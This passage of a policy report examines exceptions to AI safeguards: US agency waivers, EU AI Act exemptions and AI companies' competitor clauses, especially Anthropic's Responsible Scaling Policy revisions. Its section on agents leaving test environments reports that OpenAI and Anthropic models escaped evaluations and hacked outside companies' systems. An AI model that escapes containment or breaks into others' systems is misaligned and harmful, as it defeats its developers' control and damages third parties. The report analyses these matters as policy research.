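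So far, agencies have made almost no visible use of their written permission to waive safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

### The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Commenters on the 2023 draft warned that agencies might exploit its similar exclusion by claiming a minor security purpose for a law enforcement or immigration system. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify.

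For autonomous weapons, Vought refers agencies to the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, so the directive was still current policy in April 2025. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but lets the department waive that review in cases of "urgent military need". The civilian inventories can't show whether anyone has used this waiver, because the Defense Department does not have to submit an inventory.

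The Pentagon's waiver looks more tempting than the civilian one because it removes an entire senior review and is meant for urgent cases, which are common in war. Safeguards that make an AI system more dangerous, which would justify a civilian waiver, are presumably rare.

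## What exceptions does the EU AI Act allow, and what is known about their use?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding on companies and public bodies. Its exceptions differ mainly in who decides whether they apply. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority to use one of them, while companies decide for themselves whether others apply. There is little evidence on how often the exceptions are used, partly because many of the Act's duties haven't taken effect yet.

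In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as hiring, education and policing. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. A company that sells hiring software in 2026 without the high-risk safeguards therefore breaks none of these rules and needs no exception. The 16-month delay applies to every system on the list and will not appear in any register of exceptions.

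| Provision | Who decides that it applies | Available by December 2026? | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of live facial recognition (Article 5) | A judge or independent authority | Yes, where national law allows it | Every use, with yearly totals |
| Use before a conformity assessment (Article 46) | A national regulator | No, because the duty hasn't started | Every authorisation |
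| Finding that a listed system is not high-risk (Article 6(3)) | The provider | No, because the duty hasn't started | Every finding, in an EU database |
| National security exclusion (Article 2) | At first, whoever relies on it | Yes | Nothing |
| Research and testing exclusions (Article 2) | At first, the developer | Yes | Nothing |

### Live facial recognition by police

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, apart from three purposes. The ban covers cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they walk past. RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, which reproduces the article, gives the permitted purposes:

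- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. The judge or authority must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people it targets. Police must also notify two regulators of each use.

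In an urgent case, police can switch the system on first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so unless national law sets one, an operation at a weekend festival could be over before the authority rules on it.

A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities, including police forces.

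### Which countries have opened the exception?

Police can use live facial recognition under the Act only if their country has passed a law permitting it, and that law can allow fewer purposes than the Act does. The government must send the rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. In a country without such a law, any police use is a breach, so we can't infer from a count of zero authorisations there whether police were tempted to use the exception. This part of Article 5 doesn't bind Denmark and Ireland because of their opt-outs from EU justice policy.

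Evidence on national laws is patchy. Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, noted that many member states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had no special legislation on police use of biometric data and had only copied the EU's general rule into national law. Czech police switched off live facial recognition cameras at Prague airport in 2025, after the ban took effect.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of minor offences, including attending a banned assembly such as Budapest Pride. Article 5's exceptions do not cover minor offences. Whether the law conflicted with the ban depended partly on whether the Hungarian system worked in real time, and civil liberties groups argued that it did.

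Official data are no better so far. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviews whether the list of banned practices needs changing. In mid-2025, a few months after the bans took effect, member states told the Commission that they had little practical experience or concrete data on them. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about 2026. When the Commission published the report in May 2026, countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the enforcement rules started only on 2 August.

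Better figures should follow, because Article 5 requires national regulators to report to the Commission every year and the Commission to publish an annual summary. The reports must include the number of requests that judges and other authorities decided, and the outcomes. If a country reports 50 requests and 48 approvals, its police may ask only when they have a strong case, or its judges may approve almost anything. Approvals could also differ widely in scope, from an afternoon at one station to a month across a city.

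The reports will also leave out searches of recorded footage, the closest substitute for live recognition, which the Act treats separately. Under the rules described in a Council of the EU note on the final negotiations, police may obtain authorisation for such a search up to 48 hours afterwards, and may not conduct untargeted searches without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. According to EDRi's guide for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, these rules were expected to apply from about mid-2026, but the Omnibus has moved them to December 2027. Until then, data protection law and national law limit such searches, but the AI Act's authorisation rule does not apply.

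The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds, but it's less clear whether an hour's delay would count. If real-time use looks rare in the first reports, a researcher would need figures on retrospective searches before concluding that police had become more restrained.

### Do the exceptions legitimise live facial recognition?

In June 2023, the European Parliament supported a complete ban. National governments wanted to allow some police use, and the December 2023 deal included the exceptions. During the negotiations, the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office urged members of Parliament to resist. It warned that police use of facial recognition would otherwise "become the rule and not the exception", according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*.

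Critics object partly to the wording of Article 5, which refers to a "specifically targeted individual" who doesn't have to be a formal suspect. Verfassungsblog argues that this vague term may legitimise identifying people whom nobody is investigating for a crime. Critics also expect the exceptions to create capacity, because a police force that buys cameras and software to look for missing children then has the equipment for other purposes.

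The reply is that no EU law specifically banned live facial recognition by police before 2025, so even a ban with exceptions gives police less freedom than they had. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that Irina Orssich of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, answered concerns about national differences by pointing out that governments can only make these rules stricter.

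Defenders of the exceptions compare them with police practice before the Act, while critics compare them with Parliament's ban. If a police force used live recognition on 100 days a year before the Act, uses it on 20 under the exceptions, and would have stopped completely under the ban, then the exceptions mean 80 fewer days by the first comparison and 20 more by the second. Both comparisons are valid. In a country whose police had never used the technology, 20 days would be an increase by either one. The critics' worry about legitimacy is strongest there, because a country that passes an enabling law publicly declares the practice acceptable.

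The Prague airport case supports the defenders, because a use that had gone on for years stopped there. The Hungarian case supports the critics less than it first seems to, because Hungary's parliament went beyond the exceptions instead of relying on them. Evidence from two countries can't settle the question for the rest of the EU.

### Using a system before its assessment is finished

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers assess many systems themselves, but some systems need an assessment by an outside body. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a system before the assessment is complete.

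RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* reproduces the grounds: exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. During an epidemic, for instance, a hospital region might want software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, months before the conformity assessment is complete.

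Someone must make a reasoned request, and the regulator may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. In principle, the exception lets the assessment happen later but does not lower the standard. It's hard to see how a regulator could be confident that a system meets the requirements before the assessment meant to establish this, so much will depend on how carefully regulators check.

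The regulator must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation, leaving out sensitive police details. These notices should make it possible to count the authorisations. The Commission and the other states then have 15 days to object, which gives outsiders a chance to stop a bad decision that US agencies' waivers don't provide. An authorisation lasts for a "limited period" while the assessment continues, but the Act doesn't set a maximum. NASA's old waivers show the risk of temporary permissions that nobody has to close. The Act's only protection against that risk is a duty to finish the assessment "without undue delay".

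In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after the use, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46* outlines. There is no 24-hour limit, unlike for live facial recognition.

According to the Council note, national governments had added this derogation and other law enforcement exceptions to their negotiating position, and the final deal kept all of them. Heavy use of the derogation later might just reflect the need that led governments to ask for it, as with relief clauses in trade agreements.

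No regulator can have used the exception in Article 46 yet. It lets regulators postpone a conformity assessment, but no assessment is required until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The Omnibus postponed those rules, though not Article 46 itself.

### When a provider clears its own system

Article 6(3) is likely to matter to far more companies. The Act presumes that AI used in its listed areas is high-risk, but a provider may conclude that its own system poses no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

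| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves something a person has already done | Polishing the language of a finished letter |
| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review | Flagging grades that differ from a teacher's usual marking |
| It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make | Translating documents for a case file |

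A system that profiles people can't qualify for the exception. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide to the Commission's draft guidelines, adds that a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting one decision among several small models, or by putting a disclaimer in its terms of service if its marketing invites high-risk uses.

For example, software that converts job applications into a common format might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores applicants on their personal traits would not be, because it profiles them. Many products will fall between the two, such as a tool that summarises each application and omits details it classifies as unimportant.

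The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on such cases by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline and published *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May.

A provider that decides its own system is exempt must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and give the document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database under Article 49 of the Act. This takes much less work than full compliance, which gives companies a reason to interpret the conditions generously. A regulator that later disagrees can require the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

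The database will make it possible to calculate how often providers use Article 6(3), which can't be done for most exceptions. Providers must register both the systems they accept are high-risk and those they have cleared. If they register 700 of the first kind and 300 of the second, they have used Article 6(3) for 30% of the registered systems in the listed areas. But a provider that decides its product falls outside those areas doesn't have to register it, and a provider that ignores the law won't. As with US agencies that relabelled their systems, the count of cleared systems won't show how many were cleared correctly.

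In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, which would have left only the internal document (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the form. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds for the finding or list the countries where the system is available. The public will therefore be able to see that a company said its hiring tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not the company's reasons for saying so.

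The public will see even less about police, migration and border systems, because the Act puts their entries in a non-public section of the database.

Critics object that the rule lets companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exception. Defenders reply that, before the Act, a company selling the same hiring tool didn't have to assess its risks in writing or tell a regulator that the tool existed. Both points are accurate. The effect will depend on how often authorities ask for the documents, because a company that expects nobody to read its assessment risks little by writing a weak one.

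Article 6(3) doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, so no provider can have used it yet, and some may never need it. Under the Omnibus, a system lawfully on the market before that date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If the first unit of a given type and model went on sale before then, the provider can keep selling identical copies outside those rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer's hiring software has no such deadline. A provider with a doubtful claim under Article 6(3) could avoid relying on it by releasing its product in November 2027.

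### Uses that fall outside the Act

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. This is a scope exclusion, so nobody requests permission, notifies a regulator or appears in a register. The word "exclusively" is the main limit. If an intelligence agency lends its face-matching tool to ordinary police for a burglary case, the Act covers that use.

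In practice, the agency and its supplier are the first to decide whether the national security exclusion applies, and outsiders may never learn of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held in surveillance cases that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security, but a court can apply that principle only if somebody finds out about the system and sues. The exclusion could therefore be the most used provision in the Act without leaving any evidence.

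The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, though not "testing in real world conditions". The second exists because developers could hardly test anything, including safeguards, if every experimental version of a model needed the documents and safeguards of a finished product. But it assumes that a model under test can't harm outsiders, which turned out to be wrong in summer 2026.

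### The agents that left the test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments during cybersecurity evaluations. They then used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during similar tests.

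OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the AI agent hacks before they told the public. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that they were in contact with both companies and might follow up more formally. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include duties to address the risk of losing control of the most advanced models.

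By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a report by Euronews, says the Office sent them after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a provider faces a fine if it doesn't answer such a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, and the Office can then evaluate the model itself.

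Some lawyers doubt that the Act applied to these tests, arguing that it covers models on the market, not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

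Both sides can find support in the text of the Act. The lawyers can point out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. The Commission can answer that the exclusion protects testing, and that breaking into a stranger's servers isn't testing. It can also cite the duty on providers of the most advanced models to address risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The exception for "testing in real world conditions" helps the Commission less than it might seem, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not accidents.

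If any of the escaped models was already on sale in the EU, the companies would find it much harder to claim the exclusion for testing before release. Their position could also be weaker because both have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. But the July break-ins happened before the AI Office could enforce the rules, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

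The companies did not have to decide beforehand that their tests were exempt. Police who use live facial recognition in an emergency must ask for approval within 24 hours, but a developer can run tests for years without invoking the exclusion, and its lawyers can raise it after something goes wrong. So far, outside lawyers have argued that the exclusion applies, and Faisal reports that neither company has commented publicly on the possible cases.

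The Commission's reading also has a weakness, because it makes coverage depend on how a test turns out. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model escapes in two, only those two would fall under the Act. But the precautions that might have prevented the escapes had to be in place beforehand, when, on this reading, the Act didn't apply. The Commission could reply that a developer who can't tell which test will fail has a good reason to secure all of them.

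Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI Office could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The maximum fine would be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the companies win on this point, a developer could keep its most dangerous experiments outside the Act by running them before release.

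## What do company safety frameworks allow when a competitor is less careful?

Legislators wrote the exceptions in the EU's AI Act, but AI companies write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which safeguards different AI capabilities require. A company can therefore decide in advance how far to relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to other companies' models when judging the risk from their own.

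### From an extreme emergency to an ordinary rival

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to the research centre GovAI, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent it. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities.

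In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult any government first.

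The reason for the exception changed too. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions to help stop a disaster. In 2024, it could lower its safeguards because it would add little to the danger a rival had already created. Few situations would justify the 2023 exception, because Anthropic would have needed some way to use its models against the threat, but the 2024 reason could apply whenever a careless rival had a comparable model.

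Anthropic's ordinary rule stayed strict unless the company used the clause. The May 2025 version of its framework covered what would happen if a model needed the "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft, before they were ready. Anthropic could use simpler interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete it if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place.

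Anthropic could also change the safeguards themselves. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, where the old text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It argued that the dangers in question depended little on theft by employees. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic made it without using the competitor clause. Eight days later, it activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

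### What other companies allowed themselves

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The version of April 2025 added one under the heading "marginal risk", which means the risk a model adds to what already exists. It covered a rival that developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two levels of serious danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own safeguards for that type of danger, on several conditions:

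- OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened.
- It had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It had to acknowledge the change publicly.
- It had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to validate this.

Anthropic's October 2024 clause was looser. It let the company act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and the company did not promise to stay more protective than that rival.

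In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a much vaguer sentence to its framework, saying that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted the sentence that September, but the new version still allowed it to lower the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This exception is narrower and has a clearer logic, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

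Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead put a comparison with what else is available into their definitions of danger. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. If two companies each released a model that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model would be critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, and Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools.

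These definitions work like scope exclusions, because a rival's release can move a company's model below the threshold without the company invoking an exception.

Williams and colleagues compare the reasoning to a case in which someone worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have caused a fatal disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold every operator liable.

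### Why companies want these clauses

Companies have two main reasons to want a competitor clause. First, a safeguard may achieve little once an equally capable model is available without it. Second, a careful company may fall behind. Karnofsky raises this concern, which is greatest in what the 2024 essay calls a "high-stakes, global technology race".

The two reasons support different exceptions. If a rival's model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, a filter on such questions in another company's model may protect fewer people. That could justify weakening the filter, but not weakening the company's checks on whether its own AI agents are sabotaging its research. Fear of falling behind could justify relaxing any safeguard that slows the company down.

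That fear is also easier to abuse. Several companies can each believe that they are the careful one and that the world is safer if they stay ahead. Each safeguard a company drops to keep its lead makes that belief less true.

Safeguards can also help a company compete. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that new recruits often tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is accurate, careful companies are at less of a disadvantage than the case for a competitor clause assumes.

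### Three things a company would have to know

To use a clause like OpenAI's honestly, a company must establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that all three are hard to establish, and note that company frameworks do not explain how the companies would do so.

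Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published results that come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it could invoke an exception whose conditions have not been met.

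Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Companies keep some of them secret so that attackers and competitors cannot study them, and testing a model's answers may not reveal what the developer did before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. A company that overlooks some of its rival's safeguards may think it is matching the rival when its own protections are weaker.

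Both problems should be smaller when the rival's model is free to download, because the company can test it directly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to let companies consider such models when deciding how well to secure their own. It is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

Whether a company's safeguards still reduce total risk when a rival is less careful depends on the type of harm. With deliberate misuse, the safeguards become redundant only if attackers know about the less guarded model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist who has heard of only one chatbot, for example, will use that one. With accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a rival's carelessness does not make anyone else's safeguards less useful. If each inadequately guarded model has an independent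 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two such models and about 4.9% with five.

A company that is right 80% of the time on each of the three judgments would get all three right only 51% of the time, if its errors were independent. Commercial pressure would also tend to bias its errors towards lowering the safeguards.

### How one careless company could affect the rest

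A competitor clause makes one company's safeguards depend on another's, so a change at one company can spread to others. For example, five developers' safeguards might all score 80 on an invented scale from 0 to 100 until one developer's drop to 20. If the other four do nothing, the average falls to 68. If all four have promised, as OpenAI has, to stay more protective than the rival and they settle at 21, the average falls to 20.8, and most of that drop comes from the companies that followed their own policies.

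A company that promises to stay more protective than its rival can still lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent most of this reduction, but it depends on the hardest of the three judgments, which the company makes itself.

Standards could also erode slowly. Companies might regard a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, but ten such increases in a row would raise the total by 63%. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of this "risk creep".

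A defender of these clauses can argue that companies under pressure would lower their safeguards anyway, and that OpenAI's conditions at least make them do it publicly. That is a good reason to prefer OpenAI's clause to a vague one, but the public acknowledgement also gives a company a reason to avoid using the clause. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that weakens safeguards it adopted against a risk may struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Its lawyers might prefer to revise the framework without mentioning a rival.

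### How Anthropic reversed the default

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The recommendations are much more demanding. A developer of the most capable models should be able to show that even state-backed attackers are unlikely to steal them, and that even its own chief executive could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without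 strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

An appendix on competitors lists three scenarios in which Anthropic makes firmer promises.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
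| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

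No scenario covers a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or close behind. One such company is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay, because Anthropic is then no longer clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. This becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If four competitors are near the threshold and each has an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, there is a 41% chance that all four are.

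"We will keep our safeguards unless a rival is careless" and "we will keep our safeguards only if every rival is careful" are the same promise if everyone can see how careful the rivals are. When nobody can tell, a company keeps its safeguards under the first promise and drops them under the second, as the last row of the next table shows.

| Situation | October 2024 policy | Policy since February 2026 |
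|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Required safeguards or a pause | A strong safety argument or a delay |
| All close rivals are careful | Required safeguards or a pause | Protection at least equal to theirs, or a delay |
| A close rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses for regulation | No promise to delay |
| Nobody can tell how careful the rivals are | Required safeguards or a pause | Probably no promise to delay |

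Uncertainty used to leave Anthropic's duty in place, because the company would have had no grounds for using the exception. Now uncertainty tends to remove the duty, because neither promise to delay applies without "clear" or "strong" evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its best judgment. If Williams and colleagues are right about how little companies know about each other, the last row describes the normal situation.

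The new policy keeps one formal procedure for arguments based on competitors. It applies if Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because others would pose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

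The reports that rely on this argument are the closest thing to a record of formal uses, because outsiders could count them. But Anthropic needs the procedure only if it decides that the risk is high.

### What counts as a highly capable model?

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If models normally become 9 times more powerful each year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, they would have to become 81 times more powerful in a year.

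Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. The revision also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic has promised to delay.

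*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met the threshold in a filing to US securities regulators on 10 November. The company based this conclusion on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold according to a document about the model dated a day earlier, though Anthropic was uncertain.

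METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 5 November 2026). METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, but most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

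It's unclear whether the November decision triggers either promise to delay. Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" applies to a particular model, and Anthropic did not name one in its filing. The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", which might include the expected models, but Anthropic did not say in the filing when they would arrive. It would also need evidence that it was alone in the lead, or that every close rival was careful.

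That month, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei called the postponement proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

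The appendix in the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed only the three scenarios. In April, the company added that it may also take cautionary steps, such as pausing, in other circumstances. The November delay suggests that this freedom has some practical value. The freedom to delay differs from a promise, though, because Anthropic can end a voluntary delay at any time, and the policy does not require it to explain why.

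### The dispute over version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. He also argues that Anthropic commits itself to safety only when it is in the lead, and could change its mind even then.

The complaint that Anthropic's policy lacks a gate is largely right. Outside the scenarios in its appendix, the policy does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. An Anthropic official must still approve important releases, and the company must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

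Mowshowitz is less accurate about careful competitors. The post suggests that if Anthropic tried hard to match their safeguards and failed, it would not delay. That is true of the "general upleveling" scenario, but if every close competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic has promised to delay until it matches them.

Defenders of the change mostly cite competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Critics could answer that Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later beg to be released. A company that expects competitive pressure has the same reason to bind itself in advance.

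A better defence is that the new promises give rivals who want to slow Anthropic down a reason to be careful. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet its own standard whatever its rivals did. Now, if every company close to the threshold can show that it has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them or stop. But this only works if rivals find it worthwhile to open themselves to inspection, and a single refusal would release Anthropic from that requirement.

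The two sides also disagree about whether the old promise would have restrained Anthropic. If the company would have dropped its safeguards as soon as a careless rival caught up, the new policy mainly makes its intentions clearer. If the fear of publicly breaking a promise would have held it back, the rewrite removed a real restraint. Nobody can observe which is true, because Anthropic changed the promise before it was tested. The answer matters beyond Anthropic because, as GovAI notes, frameworks like this one served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

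### Did the exception grow through use?

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's exception appears to have gradually swallowed its rule, but there is no sign that Anthropic ever used it.

The new policy states that the situation it was written for, in which one careful developer pauses alone, "has not yet arisen". The October 2024 clause also required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk if it lowered its safeguards. Anthropic's public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists lapses as small as finishing a set of tests three days late, but does not mention any use of the clause.

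Anthropic rewrote the rule instead of waiting to use the exception, partly because the exception let it lower its safeguards only once a rival had become a serious danger or was about to, and Anthropic wanted to settle its position in advance. It had also come to think that fixed lists of required safeguards were too rigid for future models, a problem unrelated to competitors. US agencies also had an exception that didn't fit their needs in 2024. They wanted more time to meet their AI safeguards, so they asked for extensions instead of waivers.

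Rewriting the policy was also less awkward than using the exception, which would have required Anthropic to conclude that a particular rival was endangering the world and then admit to adding to the danger. Anthropic needed its board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, to change the policy, and it had to publish the new text. The rewrite drew criticism, but it applied to all future models at once.

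The unused clause may still have influenced the rewrite. Once a policy allows weaker safeguards in response to a careless rival, making the whole promise depend on rivals is a smaller change. But stronger competition could explain both the broader clause of 2024 and the new policy of 2026. Google DeepMind also narrowed its own clause after seven months, which suggests that such clauses don't always expand.

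Anthropic's rewrite of its policy makes later departures harder to count. Suppose that in 2027 a less careful competitor catches up, and Anthropic releases a model without the safeguards that its 2024 policy would have required. That release would have been either a breach or a use of the exception under the 2024 text, but it could be neither under the current text. To compare the two periods, a researcher would have to judge every release against the same version of the policy.

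## When safety commitments became costly, did companies invoke their exceptions?

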